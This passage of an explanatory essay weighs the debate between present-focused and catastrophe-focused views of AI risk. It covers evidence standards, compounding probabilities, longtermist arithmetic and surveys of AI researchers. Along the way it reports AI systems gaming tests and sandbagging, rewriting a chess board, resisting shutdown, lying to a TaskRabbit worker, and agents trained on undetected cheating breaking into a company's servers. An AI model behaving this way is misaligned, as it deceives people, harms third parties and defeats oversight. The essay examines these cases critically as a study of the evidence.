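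They find similar gaps in studies of AI. In a well-known study of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), researchers instructed or trained the models to give wrong answers, so the results may only show that models follow instructions. Another study reported that models hacked the game when they played a strong chess program. One model did try to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the study's definition of a hack also covered moves that were merely unexpected, which could include bad moves. In experiments where models resisted shutdown, researchers had often given them two conflicting instructions. This is formally the same as a model wavering between recommending two desserts, which nobody would see as a threat to humanity.

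They published this criticism a year before the Hugging Face attack. Many of the experiments they discuss asked a model to play a role in a fictional story, and they compare models to actors, whose crimes on stage don't predict how they will behave elsewhere. That comparison doesn't account for an attack on a real company. But their demand for rates still applies, because a single incident shows that something can happen, not how often. In the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers on environmental policy add that the conditions were extreme. OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, confined them in a poorly secured environment, and deliberately disabled safeguards that it uses in its products. The writers compare such tests with flights that push prototype aircraft to their limits. A prototype's failure doesn't lead people to expect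 airliners to crash, but only because engineers normally understand the fault and fix it before passengers board.

Alexander and the Breakthrough Journal writers explain the attack in nearly the same way. The Breakthrough Journal writers say that training had rewarded undetected cheating and that the agents then used the same tactics in a new setting. Alexander also describes a system that repeats what brought it success before. They disagree over how far to generalise and over the word "misalignment", which the Breakthrough Journal writers consider incoherent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses a third label, "normal accident", which the sociologist Charles Perrow coined for failures that complex, tightly connected systems will sooner or later produce, whatever their parts are like.

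The attack is good evidence that training can teach a system to break rules to complete a task, and that a capable system can then do real harm if containment fails. It is weaker evidence about products that still have their safeguards. It offers little evidence about whether a machine would hide its aims for years and then seize power, since these agents were working on a test and their activity was discovered within weeks. People who accept all these facts can still reasonably disagree about how far to extrapolate from them.

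### Arguments with many steps

A longer extrapolation needs more steps, and the argument can fail at each one. Suppose the case for catastrophe has five steps: people build machines that surpass them at strategy, the machines pursue long-term goals, those goals conflict with human interests, developers fail to correct them, and the machines take control permanently. If each step has a probability of 80% and the steps are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so someone who finds each step likely may be too confident of the conclusion.

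| Probability of each step | Chance that all of five steps hold | Chance that all of ten steps hold |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

Multiplying probabilities magnifies disagreements about the individual steps. If one researcher gives each of the five steps 90% and another gives each 60%, both think every step more likely than not, yet their estimates of catastrophe are 59% and 8%. A 33% chance of catastrophe would be terrifying, so the calculation also supports sceptics less than they might hope.

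One reply is that the steps may be correlated. A machine that surpasses people at strategy, for instance, is also better able to stop them from correcting it. Suppose each step still has a probability of 80% on its own, but 95% if the step before it holds. The chance of all five is then 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 65%. Correlation cannot raise this chance above 80%, the probability of a single step.

Correlation between the steps can also lower the probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it tried to steal them, they say, its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Bad behaviour would then make wide deployment less likely. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five steps fails each time, though not always the same one. Catastrophe is then impossible, even though each step has a probability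 of 80%.

Several routes may also lead to the same outcome. Three independent routes with a 33% chance each would together give about 70%. If all three depend on the same first two steps, the total falls to about 57%, and adding more such routes could not raise it above 64%, the chance that both steps hold. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis would add more to the total than most routes, because it does not require a superhuman machine.

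Both sides use reasoning of this form. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a "long causal chain" connects AI capabilities with effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. They also rely on layers of protection such as financial controls and safety regulation. If there were three independent layers and each stopped 80% of failures, fewer than 1% would get through. The AI Futures Project compares superintelligent AI with a national intelligence service, which can get past precautions that stop ordinary criminals. Such an opponent could get past all the layers together, so this too is partly a dispute about whether failures are correlated.

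The AI Futures Project also denies that a danger is small just because it depends on a list of unproven assumptions. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a disagreement between people who projected the growth of COVID-19 and people who relied on the fact that such disasters are rare. In the group's account, the doubters objected that a pandemic required several things that nobody had yet proved, for example that the virus would spread as well abroad as in China, which it did. The group admits that it has picked a warning that came true, and mentions the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910 as one that did not. A fair test would count how many past warnings based on similar reasoning came true.

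### When a risk is "speculative"

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is more exact than one based on the number of steps. They call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is zero and further observation or research could settle the question. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They were uncertain because their measurements of its course were imprecise, and later measurements settled the question. An analyst's 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation would probably not settle whether one will happen, so that risk is not speculative in this sense.

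Critics consider catastrophic misalignment speculative because the argument for it depends on assumptions that may not hold for the systems people actually build. In the best-known thought experiment, a machine with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. This assumes that somebody would give great power to a machine that took commands absurdly literally, even though such a machine should already have failed much easier tests.

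The AI Futures Project argues that this distinction is incoherent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed by a factor of ten. Unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could settle the nuclear question too. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put either risk at 0% or 100%. The group accepts that AI is the harder case but calls the difference "more a matter of degree than a sharp qualitative difference". It adds that even if the distinction held, great uncertainty about a danger would not justify acting as if there were certainly no danger.

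The two sorts of uncertainty overlap, but the distinction is still useful because research can answer some questions within a few years and not others. The asteroid example also doesn't support ignoring speculative risks, since astronomers kept measuring until they had an answer. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want to ignore such risks either, and they recommend more research on risks, early warning systems and mandatory incident reporting. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about" and that he is glad people study them. The AI Futures Project interprets the essay as advising policymakers not to focus on such risks, which is only partly right. The essay opposes using these risks as a reason to restrict access to powerful AI, and the serious disagreement is about those restrictions.

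### How evenly each side applies its own standard

People who hold the present-focused position usually ask for documented harm, testimony from people whom a system has affected, and audits of systems in use, such as ProPublica's investigation of reoffending scores. They have good reason to prefer this evidence to a developer's own tests. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

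Records of AI harm are incomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it omits harms that never made the news. No database could record an unrecoverable catastrophe in time to be useful. The future-focused side therefore relies on theory, extrapolation and controlled tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't always meet the present-focused standard themselves. They list the erosion of social trust and democratic backsliding among AI's serious risks. The AI Futures Project objects that nobody has a precise model of the damage to social trust either, or knows whether AI will weaken trust or strengthen it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe research on the harms of social media as inconclusive and contested. They also extrapolate from earlier technologies, expecting AI to cause harm partly because those did, especially during the Industrial Revolution.

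Narayanan and Kapoor were stricter about elections. In a December 2024 essay listed in *At a glance*, they looked at 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". The following year they observed that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. They held a popular fear about existing technology to the same standard as fears about future technology. They may not be typical, however, since their newsletter has moved its focus from harmful products already in use to the medium term.

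Future-focused researchers have had trouble meeting their own standard for controlled tests. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had yet passed formal peer review, and later writers sometimes treated preliminary findings as firm. A famous example is the report that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and lied to the worker about why it needed help. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. Summerfield and colleagues add that research on AI's social harms can also be accused of selective reporting.

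Counting good results as evidence of safety is a harder test of even-handedness. If a machine can hide its goals from its testers, as Häggström fears, its good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety, but it is still some evidence if bad behaviour is evidence of danger. Suppose that dangerous systems misbehave in 20% of tests and safe ones in 5%. One bad result then multiplies the odds that a system is dangerous by 20/5, or four, while one good result multiplies them by 80/95, a reduction of about a sixth. If dangerous and safe systems misbehaved equally often, neither result would be evidence of danger or safety.

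Sceptics need to be able to name something that would worry them before a disaster. The Platformer columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, lists three reasons people gave for dismissing the Hugging Face attack: it was a marketing stunt, software has no intentions, and the models had merely absorbed stories about hackers. A stunt would not be evidence of danger, but the columnist replies that OpenAI had lost control of its models and that law enforcement got involved. The other two reasons concern the cause of the attack, and the company's servers were broken into whatever the cause. The Breakthrough Journal writers say, more specifically, that they see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards. That is relevant to whether those products are safe, but anyone who waited for such evidence before worrying would get it only once the public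 was using a dangerous product.

Both sides also rely on testimony, though from different people. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* discusses Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The article criticizes journalists for assuming that such insiders must know best, and cites the linguist Emily Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. A person who was refused a loan by a program can testify to what happened, whereas an engineer who forecasts extinction is giving an opinion. Engineers may, however, have seen test results that outsiders haven't.

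### Principle or degree

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two worldviews, each with its own "interpretations of evidence" and "epistemic tools", and say that the AI Futures reply "mostly talks past us". They don't expect data to resolve the disagreement. When the AI 2027 team asks them what the world will look like in 2035, they decline to give a scenario, because they think that kind of forecasting makes sense only within the other worldview.

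This dispute is almost entirely about whether scenarios should count as evidence, but both sides can check how past scenarios turned out. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, published a scenario covering the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", and Kokotajlo has conceded to one of them that its predictions about social effects mostly got the direction wrong. One scenario is a small sample, but it suggests that such forecasts are more reliable about AI's capabilities than about its social effects.

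Elsewhere, each side accepts the other's kinds of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, and treat it as an important engineering problem. Summerfield and colleagues accept that there are good theoretical reasons to think scheming is possible, and say they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously. The AI Futures Project uses surveys of doctors and programmers. People differ in how much weight they give each kind of evidence. Some forecasters, for example, trust theoretical arguments much more than others do.

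The disagreement comes closest to being one of principle when it concerns law. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in May 2026, they argued for making society more resilient rather than imposing extraordinary restrictions. Taken literally, their principle would rule out restrictions based on any theory of AI risk that reasonable people reject, however strong the argument for it. The AI Futures Project doubts that measures against entrenched bias would satisfy the same principle.

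Both sides favour transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, without waiting for a catastrophe. They disagree about how much evidence a more burdensome restriction needs, and whether theory and laboratory results can supply enough of it. The difference is large, but it is one of degree. New findings are more likely to narrow it if people say beforehand which results would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor have joined several attempts to agree on such indicators.

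## Disagreement about uncertainty, probability and value

Two people can accept the same evidence about AI and still disagree about what to do, because they handle the remaining uncertainty differently. People who put present harms first often say that the future is too uncertain. They may mean that a future harm is improbable, that nobody can give it a probability, that its probability is too low to act on, or that nothing anyone does now would help. These are separate claims, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

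### Four meanings of "too uncertain"

Some of the disagreement is about credences, meaning how probable people think the harm is. Bristow and colleagues observed that many on the present-focused side consider the chance of losing control of AI negligible. On the future-focused side, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) say in *The case for strong longtermism* that even a highly conservative estimate would give at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse over the coming century.

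Another objection is that nobody can give a probability at all. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to it when they call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero. Future-focused writers usually reply that a rough number is good enough. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that estimates need not be accurate, because often the risk only has to exceed some low value. Greaves and MacAskill have "some sympathy" with the objection that their own probabilities are arbitrary, but they think a number can be unreasonable even when no argument conclusively rules it out. A middle position is to give a range, such as 0.01% to 10%, and refuse to narrow it.

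After estimating a risk's probability, people still need to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Stix and Maas mention one threshold for far-reaching action and another for further investigation, and the same person can set the second much lower. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, support research on risks they consider speculative but oppose using those risks to justify restricting access to AI. Future-focused writers tend to accept a low threshold for action as well as for research if enough is at stake.

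The last meaning concerns tractability, or whether work done now would make a difference. Prunkl and Whittlestone read Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars as this kind of doubt. Stix and Maas describe a more developed version, in which future systems or politics may differ so much from today's that researchers should wait until things are clearer. They doubt that many people hold this view firmly. They reply that present work may stay relevant longer than the doubters assume, and that waiting has a downside, because a young field of policy becomes more rigid as public perceptions and interests settle. This rigidity is a reason to expect early work to have more influence, though that influence could be bad if the work is mistaken.

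Greaves and MacAskill are more optimistic about tractability. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen, but they admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide such estimates.

### A worked example

To see how these disagreements affect a decision, suppose a government can pay for only one of two programmes. Programme A saves 500,000 lives for certain. Programme B reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. In expectation, B saves 8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000 lives. Someone who counts all lives equally and wants to save as many as possible in expectation will choose B, even though it has only a one in 10,000 chance of making any difference.

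| Change to the example | Value of A | Value of B | Better option | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 800,000 | B | |
| B's reduction is ten times smaller | 500,000 | 80,000 | A | Fact |
| The government ignores chances below one in 1,000 | 500,000 | 0 | A | Threshold |
| The world's poorest tenth count double, and A saves only them | 1,000,000 | 880,000 | A | Value |
| The catastrophe would also prevent 100 trillion future lives, which count equally | 500,000 | About 10 billion | B | Value |

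The size of B's reduction is a question of fact, however hard it is to answer. It depends on how probable the catastrophe is and how much of the risk B removes. If the risk is 10%, B has to remove a thousandth of it; if the risk is 0.1%, B has to remove a tenth to achieve the same reduction. Two people whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100 can therefore both choose B. But someone who puts the risk at one in a million should choose A, because even eliminating the risk would save only 8,000 lives in expectation.

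A person who gives only a range of probabilities may be unable to rank the options. If B's reduction is between 0.001 and 0.01 percentage points, B saves between 80,000 and 800,000 lives in expectation, and A's 500,000 falls inside that range. Under the usual rule for ranges, one option is better only if it is better at every probability in the range, so neither option is better than the other.

Giving priority to the worst off favours A only if A helps them more than B does. B would also protect the poorest tenth of the world, so doubling their weight also raises B's value, though by less. With these numbers, A is better if each of the poorest counts for more than about 1.7 other people.

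Whether future people count is a question of value, but how many there will be and whether the catastrophe would prevent their lives are questions of fact. If enough people survived to rebuild, most of those lives might still happen. And if someone treats B's chance as zero, multiplying it by 100 trillion still gives zero, so counting future people doesn't change their choice.

### When a chance is too small to count

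Anyone who sets a probability threshold has to say what it applies to. In the example, the catastrophe itself might have a probability of 10%, which hardly anyone would ignore, while B changes that probability by only one in 10,000. Applying the threshold to the change can give inconsistent results. If 1,000 donors each paid for a thousandth of B, each would make a difference of one in 10 million. Someone who ignored chances below one in a million would advise every donor against giving but approve of a government buying the whole programme.

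There is still a good reason to want some threshold. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a billion billion). The gamble saves 1,000 times as many people in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die. Philosophers call a decision rule that always favours such gambles "fanatical".

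Avoiding fanaticism also has a drawback, as Greaves and MacAskill explain with an argument by Beckstead and Thomas. The argument starts with a certain benefit and repeatedly swaps it for one that is much larger but very slightly less likely. Every swap seems to be an improvement, but the series ends with a tiny chance of something enormous. Anyone who prefers the original benefit to that final gamble has to reject at least one swap, no matter how much larger it would make the benefit, even though it would barely lower the probability.

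Greaves and MacAskill also argue that reducing AI risk doesn't depend on such extreme odds. People sensibly wear a helmet for a 35-mile cycle ride, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and they estimate that $1 billion would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. This is a good answer for governments but less convincing for a donor with $10,000, whose proportional share of that reduction would be one in ten billion. They accept that the probabilities may be too small at that level, and they list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case.

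### The longtermist argument

In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe longtermism roughly as the view that people living now should make improving the distant future one of their main moral aims. Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger version, in which the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, starting about 100 years from now.

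The argument starts with the number of people who might live in the future. The main estimate is at least 10²⁴, which includes some chance that humanity settles space or that conscious digital beings exist. The most restricted estimate excludes both possibilities and assumes 10 billion lives per century for a million years, which gives 10¹⁴, or the 100 trillion used in the example.

The next step is to show that people can affect such a distant future. Most effects fade, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that some persist because the world can settle into a lasting state. Extinction is one such state. Another is permanent rule by a superintelligent machine, or by a dictator who uses one to prevent any rebellion. A small change in the chance of ending up in such a state could matter for as long as the state lasts.

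They then compare spending $1 billion on insecticide-treated bednets with spending it on preventing an AI catastrophe. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $1 billion would save about 250,000 people from malaria. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% and $1 billion removes 1% of that chance, the risk falls by 0.001 percentage points. With 100 trillion lives at stake, this saves 1 billion lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as the bednets.

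Bednets are a demanding standard for present-focused AI ethics as well. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, use the term "neartermist benchmark" for the most good that anyone could plausibly do within the next hundred years or so. People who audit bail software seldom claim to save more lives per dollar than a malaria charity does. The case for such audits usually depends on justice, or on the responsibility of the people who build and buy the software. A present-focused researcher can therefore reject the longtermist calculation without having a better one, but has to explain why lives saved per dollar is the wrong measure.

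The calculation is also sensitive to its inputs. Greaves and MacAskill show that if the chance of catastrophe were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, the spending would do less good than buying bednets. They consider this combination of numbers unreasonable but acknowledge that the point is contentious. The 2020 blog essay *against longtermism* objects that by "fiddling with the numbers" people could use this kind of reasoning to take money from any charitable cause. The objection is weaker against the restricted estimate, which leaves less room for such adjustments, and strongest against the main estimate, where even a tiny credence in space settlement outweighs everything else.

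### Objections from other values

Prunkl and Whittlestone name two questions of value that could divide AI researchers: whether people have a special obligation to those alive now, and whether they should help the worst off first. Philosophers have debated both at length.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but people who are never born are not worse off, so the loss of 100 trillion future lives does not make extinction any worse. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument about extinction may fail on such a view. They reply that permanent rule by a machine or a dictator is different, because a large population would exist either way and the rule would affect how well those people live. Most person-affecting theories they consider plausible would still count that effect.

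They also point out that most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born. Someone who thinks governments owe future people nothing would have to give up one of the main reasons for preventing climate change. This is a good argument for giving future people some weight, but it doesn't show that they should have the same weight as people alive now.

Another objection is that some duties come before any calculation. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, mentions that duties of reparation may take precedence over the welfare of people in the far future. This is close to the present-focused complaint that biased software spreads historical injustice. If the state owes a remedy to the people it has wronged, spending the money on other people's descendants doesn't fulfill that duty.

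Giving priority to the worst off usually means that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Prunkl and Whittlestone expect people who believe this to choose work on fairness and social justice, whatever they think about certainty and extremity. Greaves and MacAskill think their argument survives one version of the view. In the example, a weight of 1.7 was enough to reverse the ranking, but if we also count 100 trillion future people, the weight would have to be about 20,000. A moderate preference for the worst off therefore makes a difference mainly for people who already leave out the distant future.

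Other philosophers reject adding up benefits across people. On an anti-aggregative view, a tiny benefit to each of a vast number of people cannot outweigh a very large benefit to one person. B only slightly improves each individual's chances, so such a view can favour A however many people there are. Greaves and MacAskill object that this view would also undermine the duty to vote or to reduce one's carbon emissions, since no other individual gains much from either. But they admit that voters don't have to give up a chance to save many identified people. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that longtermism and anti-aggregative views conflict so deeply that longtermists would do better to argue against those views than to adjust their own.

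One can also favour more work on catastrophes without appealing to the interests of future people. Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which together imply at least a 17% chance in the next 100 years of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade, which gives an American alive today roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They conclude that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations don't matter. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

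*prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, an online essay, suggests by contrast that people probably need some concern for future generations to prioritise AI safety strongly. The two claims are compatible, since doing "much more than now" about AI safety can still fall well short of making it the top priority. If a critic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, the argument from present people's interests gives them little reason to worry about AI in particular. That disagreement is about a probability, even if the two sides call it a dispute about longtermism.

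### Cluelessness and the value of survival

Even someone who gives future people full weight may doubt that anyone can tell what will help them. Philosophers call this cluelessness. An ordinary shopping trip can change who meets whom, and so which people exist centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects plausibly cancel out between everyday choices, because nobody has a reason to expect one choice to turn out better than the other.

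The problem is harder when people acting on a plan lack some crucial idea. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would have known nothing of the benefits of science and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. People today could be making a comparable mistake about AI. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a person can reserve some probability for possibilities nobody has thought of and still act rationally on the rest. They add that it would be too pessimistic to think safety research is at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. This shows that acting can be reasonable, but it gives little guidance on the size of the expected benefit, which the calculation requires.

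*On the Prospects of Longtermism* gives a further reason for caution. It holds that harming is easier than benefiting, so accidental effects are more likely to be harmful. If so, unforeseen effects may not cancel out. But bednets have accidental effects too, so this is a reason against AI safety work only if its accidental effects are likely to be larger or worse than those of bednets.

Thorstad makes a different criticism. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully and that adding them up makes sense, but he disputes the mathematics. Among other claims, he challenges Nick Bostrom's that if 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth over the next billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives. All those people would live only if humanity survived all 10 million centuries. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting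 that long requires an extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15% to 20%, and preventing one catastrophe does not by itself lower the risk of later ones.

Thorstad therefore recalculates the number of future lives with a constant background risk. At 20% per century, the restricted estimate of 100 trillion lives falls to 40 billion, and the $1 billion goes from being 4,000 times as good as bednets to 1.6 times as good. In the invented example, B would still be better, with 4 million future lives added to the 800,000 present ones. But if B's reduction were also ten times smaller, its total would be 480,000, and A would be slightly better. Two people who agree that future people count equally could still choose differently because they disagree about these numbers.

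Thorstad adds that the population may not stay near 10 billion. He cites a projection that if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. He acknowledges that projections that far ahead are uncertain, but so is the assumption of a million stable years.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that believing the danger is very high can weaken the longtermist case for reducing it. Suppose each century of human life has value *v* and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is only four centuries' worth when the risk is 20%. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*, whatever *r* is, so halving it from 20% to 10% is worth no more than halving it from 2% to 1%. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also makes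 survival less valuable, because a later catastrophe is more likely.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth ten centuries of human life, compared with a twentieth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. Thorstad calls the idea that the risk will soon fall to a very low level the "time of perils" hypothesis, and thinks it is poorly supported. Researchers who consider AI very dangerous have to defend some version of this hypothesis if they justify their work by the vast number of future lives, but not if they justify it by the need to protect people alive today.

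*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the long-run risk may be much lower than he fears. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to be nearly certain either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they won't. It also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought an extinction risk of 0.1% per year was at least ten times too high, which would put the risk at no more than about 1% per century. But that figure is a long-run average, and many longtermists believe that AI has made the present century far more dangerous.

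### Ordinary risk analysis

In 2023 Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher proposed that the two sides adopt the methods companies use to manage many kinds of risk at once. An analyst estimates the likelihood and impact of each risk and places it on a grid called a risk matrix. In their tentative illustration, runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias and discrimination have an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it. It should consider all its risks together and keep its effort proportionate to each risk.

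One analogy compares AI with a chemical company that worries about spills today and about whether its carbon-intensive business can survive. Two executives might each raise one of these problems, and a sensible board would plan for both. Applied to AI, this reasoning removes the apparent disagreement between people who think taking one risk seriously means denying the other. A critic could also accept that extinction is a risk worth assessing and argue that society should tolerate it for now, which would be clearer than calling it a fantasy.

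The method doesn't settle the order of priority, however, because analysts who agree on every grade can still get opposite rankings if they scale the grades differently. Suppose they grade likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, giving biased software 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and loss of control 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Multiplying the grades puts bias first, by 10 to 5. But if each step in likelihood means a tenfold increase and each step in impact a hundredfold one, loss of control comes out 100 times worse.

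The other disagreements reappear in the same way. Whoever grades the impact has to decide how to compare an unjust prison sentence with a death, and whether to count people who haven't been born. Deciding to tolerate a risk means setting a probability threshold, and which response is proportionate depends on whether any response would work. A chemical company's board has the authority to settle these questions for the company, but nobody has that authority over AI researchers in general.

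Sætra and Danaher expect disagreement over probabilities and impacts to continue even if people use their method, but they hope that people will at least separate their assessment of a risk from their view of the politics of discussing it. They also recognise that some scholars consider the very idea of measuring risks objectively to be political. Critics who think that extinction warnings serve AI companies' interests may see no reason to fill in the matrix, since even including extinction would, in their view, concede something to those companies.

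## Surveys of researchers and experiments on the public

Surveys can show how many people worry about both biased software and machines escaping human control. Experiments can test whether making people think about one danger reduces their concern about the other, as the distraction claim predicts.

### What AI researchers worry about

AI Impacts runs the longest series of surveys, which began in 2016 and covers people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, followed by a fourth wave. The 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), became known for the median respondent's estimate of a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Yet 68% of respondents in that wave thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were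 more likely than bad ones.

AI Impacts collected the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, describes the method. The survey team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. After removing people invited by mistake, the team analysed 1,580 responses. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at such venues.

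Respondents rated how much concern various scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. Some 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% said so about dangerous groups acquiring tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian control of populations, and about growing inequality. The share was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for AI that causes a catastrophe.

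These totals limit how many people can hold only one of the concerns. If the same people rated every scenario, at least 29% were seriously concerned about both false information and a powerful AI with the wrong goals, because 83% and 46% add up to 129%. So at least 63% of those with the future-focused concern about AI goals also had the present-focused concern about false information. Only 35% to 55% of those seriously concerned about false information were also seriously concerned about AI goals.

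The survey also asked for the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18%. Portfolio also reports that 51% of respondents across three versions of the question gave at least 10%. This makes the doubling look less dramatic, because the median would have dropped if only a few more people had answered lower.

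Answers to such questions also depend heavily on wording. The respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2098. The two events sound almost the same, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the dates are 56 years apart. People whose forecasts vary this much with the wording may not have a settled estimate of the probability of extinction either.

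O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London object to asking for such probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they argue that the question treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. For their own survey, they emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They first released results in 2025. Their main question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the answers into about 50 categories, placing some answers in more than one.

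No single worry dominated among the AI researchers surveyed. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. In a public article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the survey team, answers "Our survey suggests not".

That answer doesn't follow from the data. Only 4.5% named bias and 4.0% privacy, but nobody would conclude that AI researchers are unconcerned about those. A question about the greatest worry measures only which worry comes first. Someone who names unemployment may still see a 10% chance of extinction, and Portfolio also notes that the two surveys don't contradict each other. In addition, O’Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the three categories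 account for up to 8.4% of answers, about as many as misinformation.

| Survey | What respondents did | Two present-focused worries | Two future-focused worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Rated each scenario; share seeing substantial or extreme concern | False information 83%, manipulation of opinion 77% | AI with badly set goals 46%, catastrophe 43% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | Named one greatest worry | Misinformation 8.8%, bias 4.5% | Alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% |

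Despite the dispute over their methods, both surveys found that more researchers worry about false information than about losing control of AI, and that a substantial minority worry about losing control. Their results differ mainly in the size of that minority, and the surveys' different questions are enough to explain the gap.

O'Donovan and colleagues also reported results that bear on displacement. Half of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks, was inevitable. These respondents were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their one worry (5% against 1%), but also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%), a typical present-focused concern. Because respondents could give only one answer, higher shares for these worries had to be offset by lower shares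 for others, such as hype (2% against 10%). For privacy, at least, expecting powerful AI did not go with less worry.

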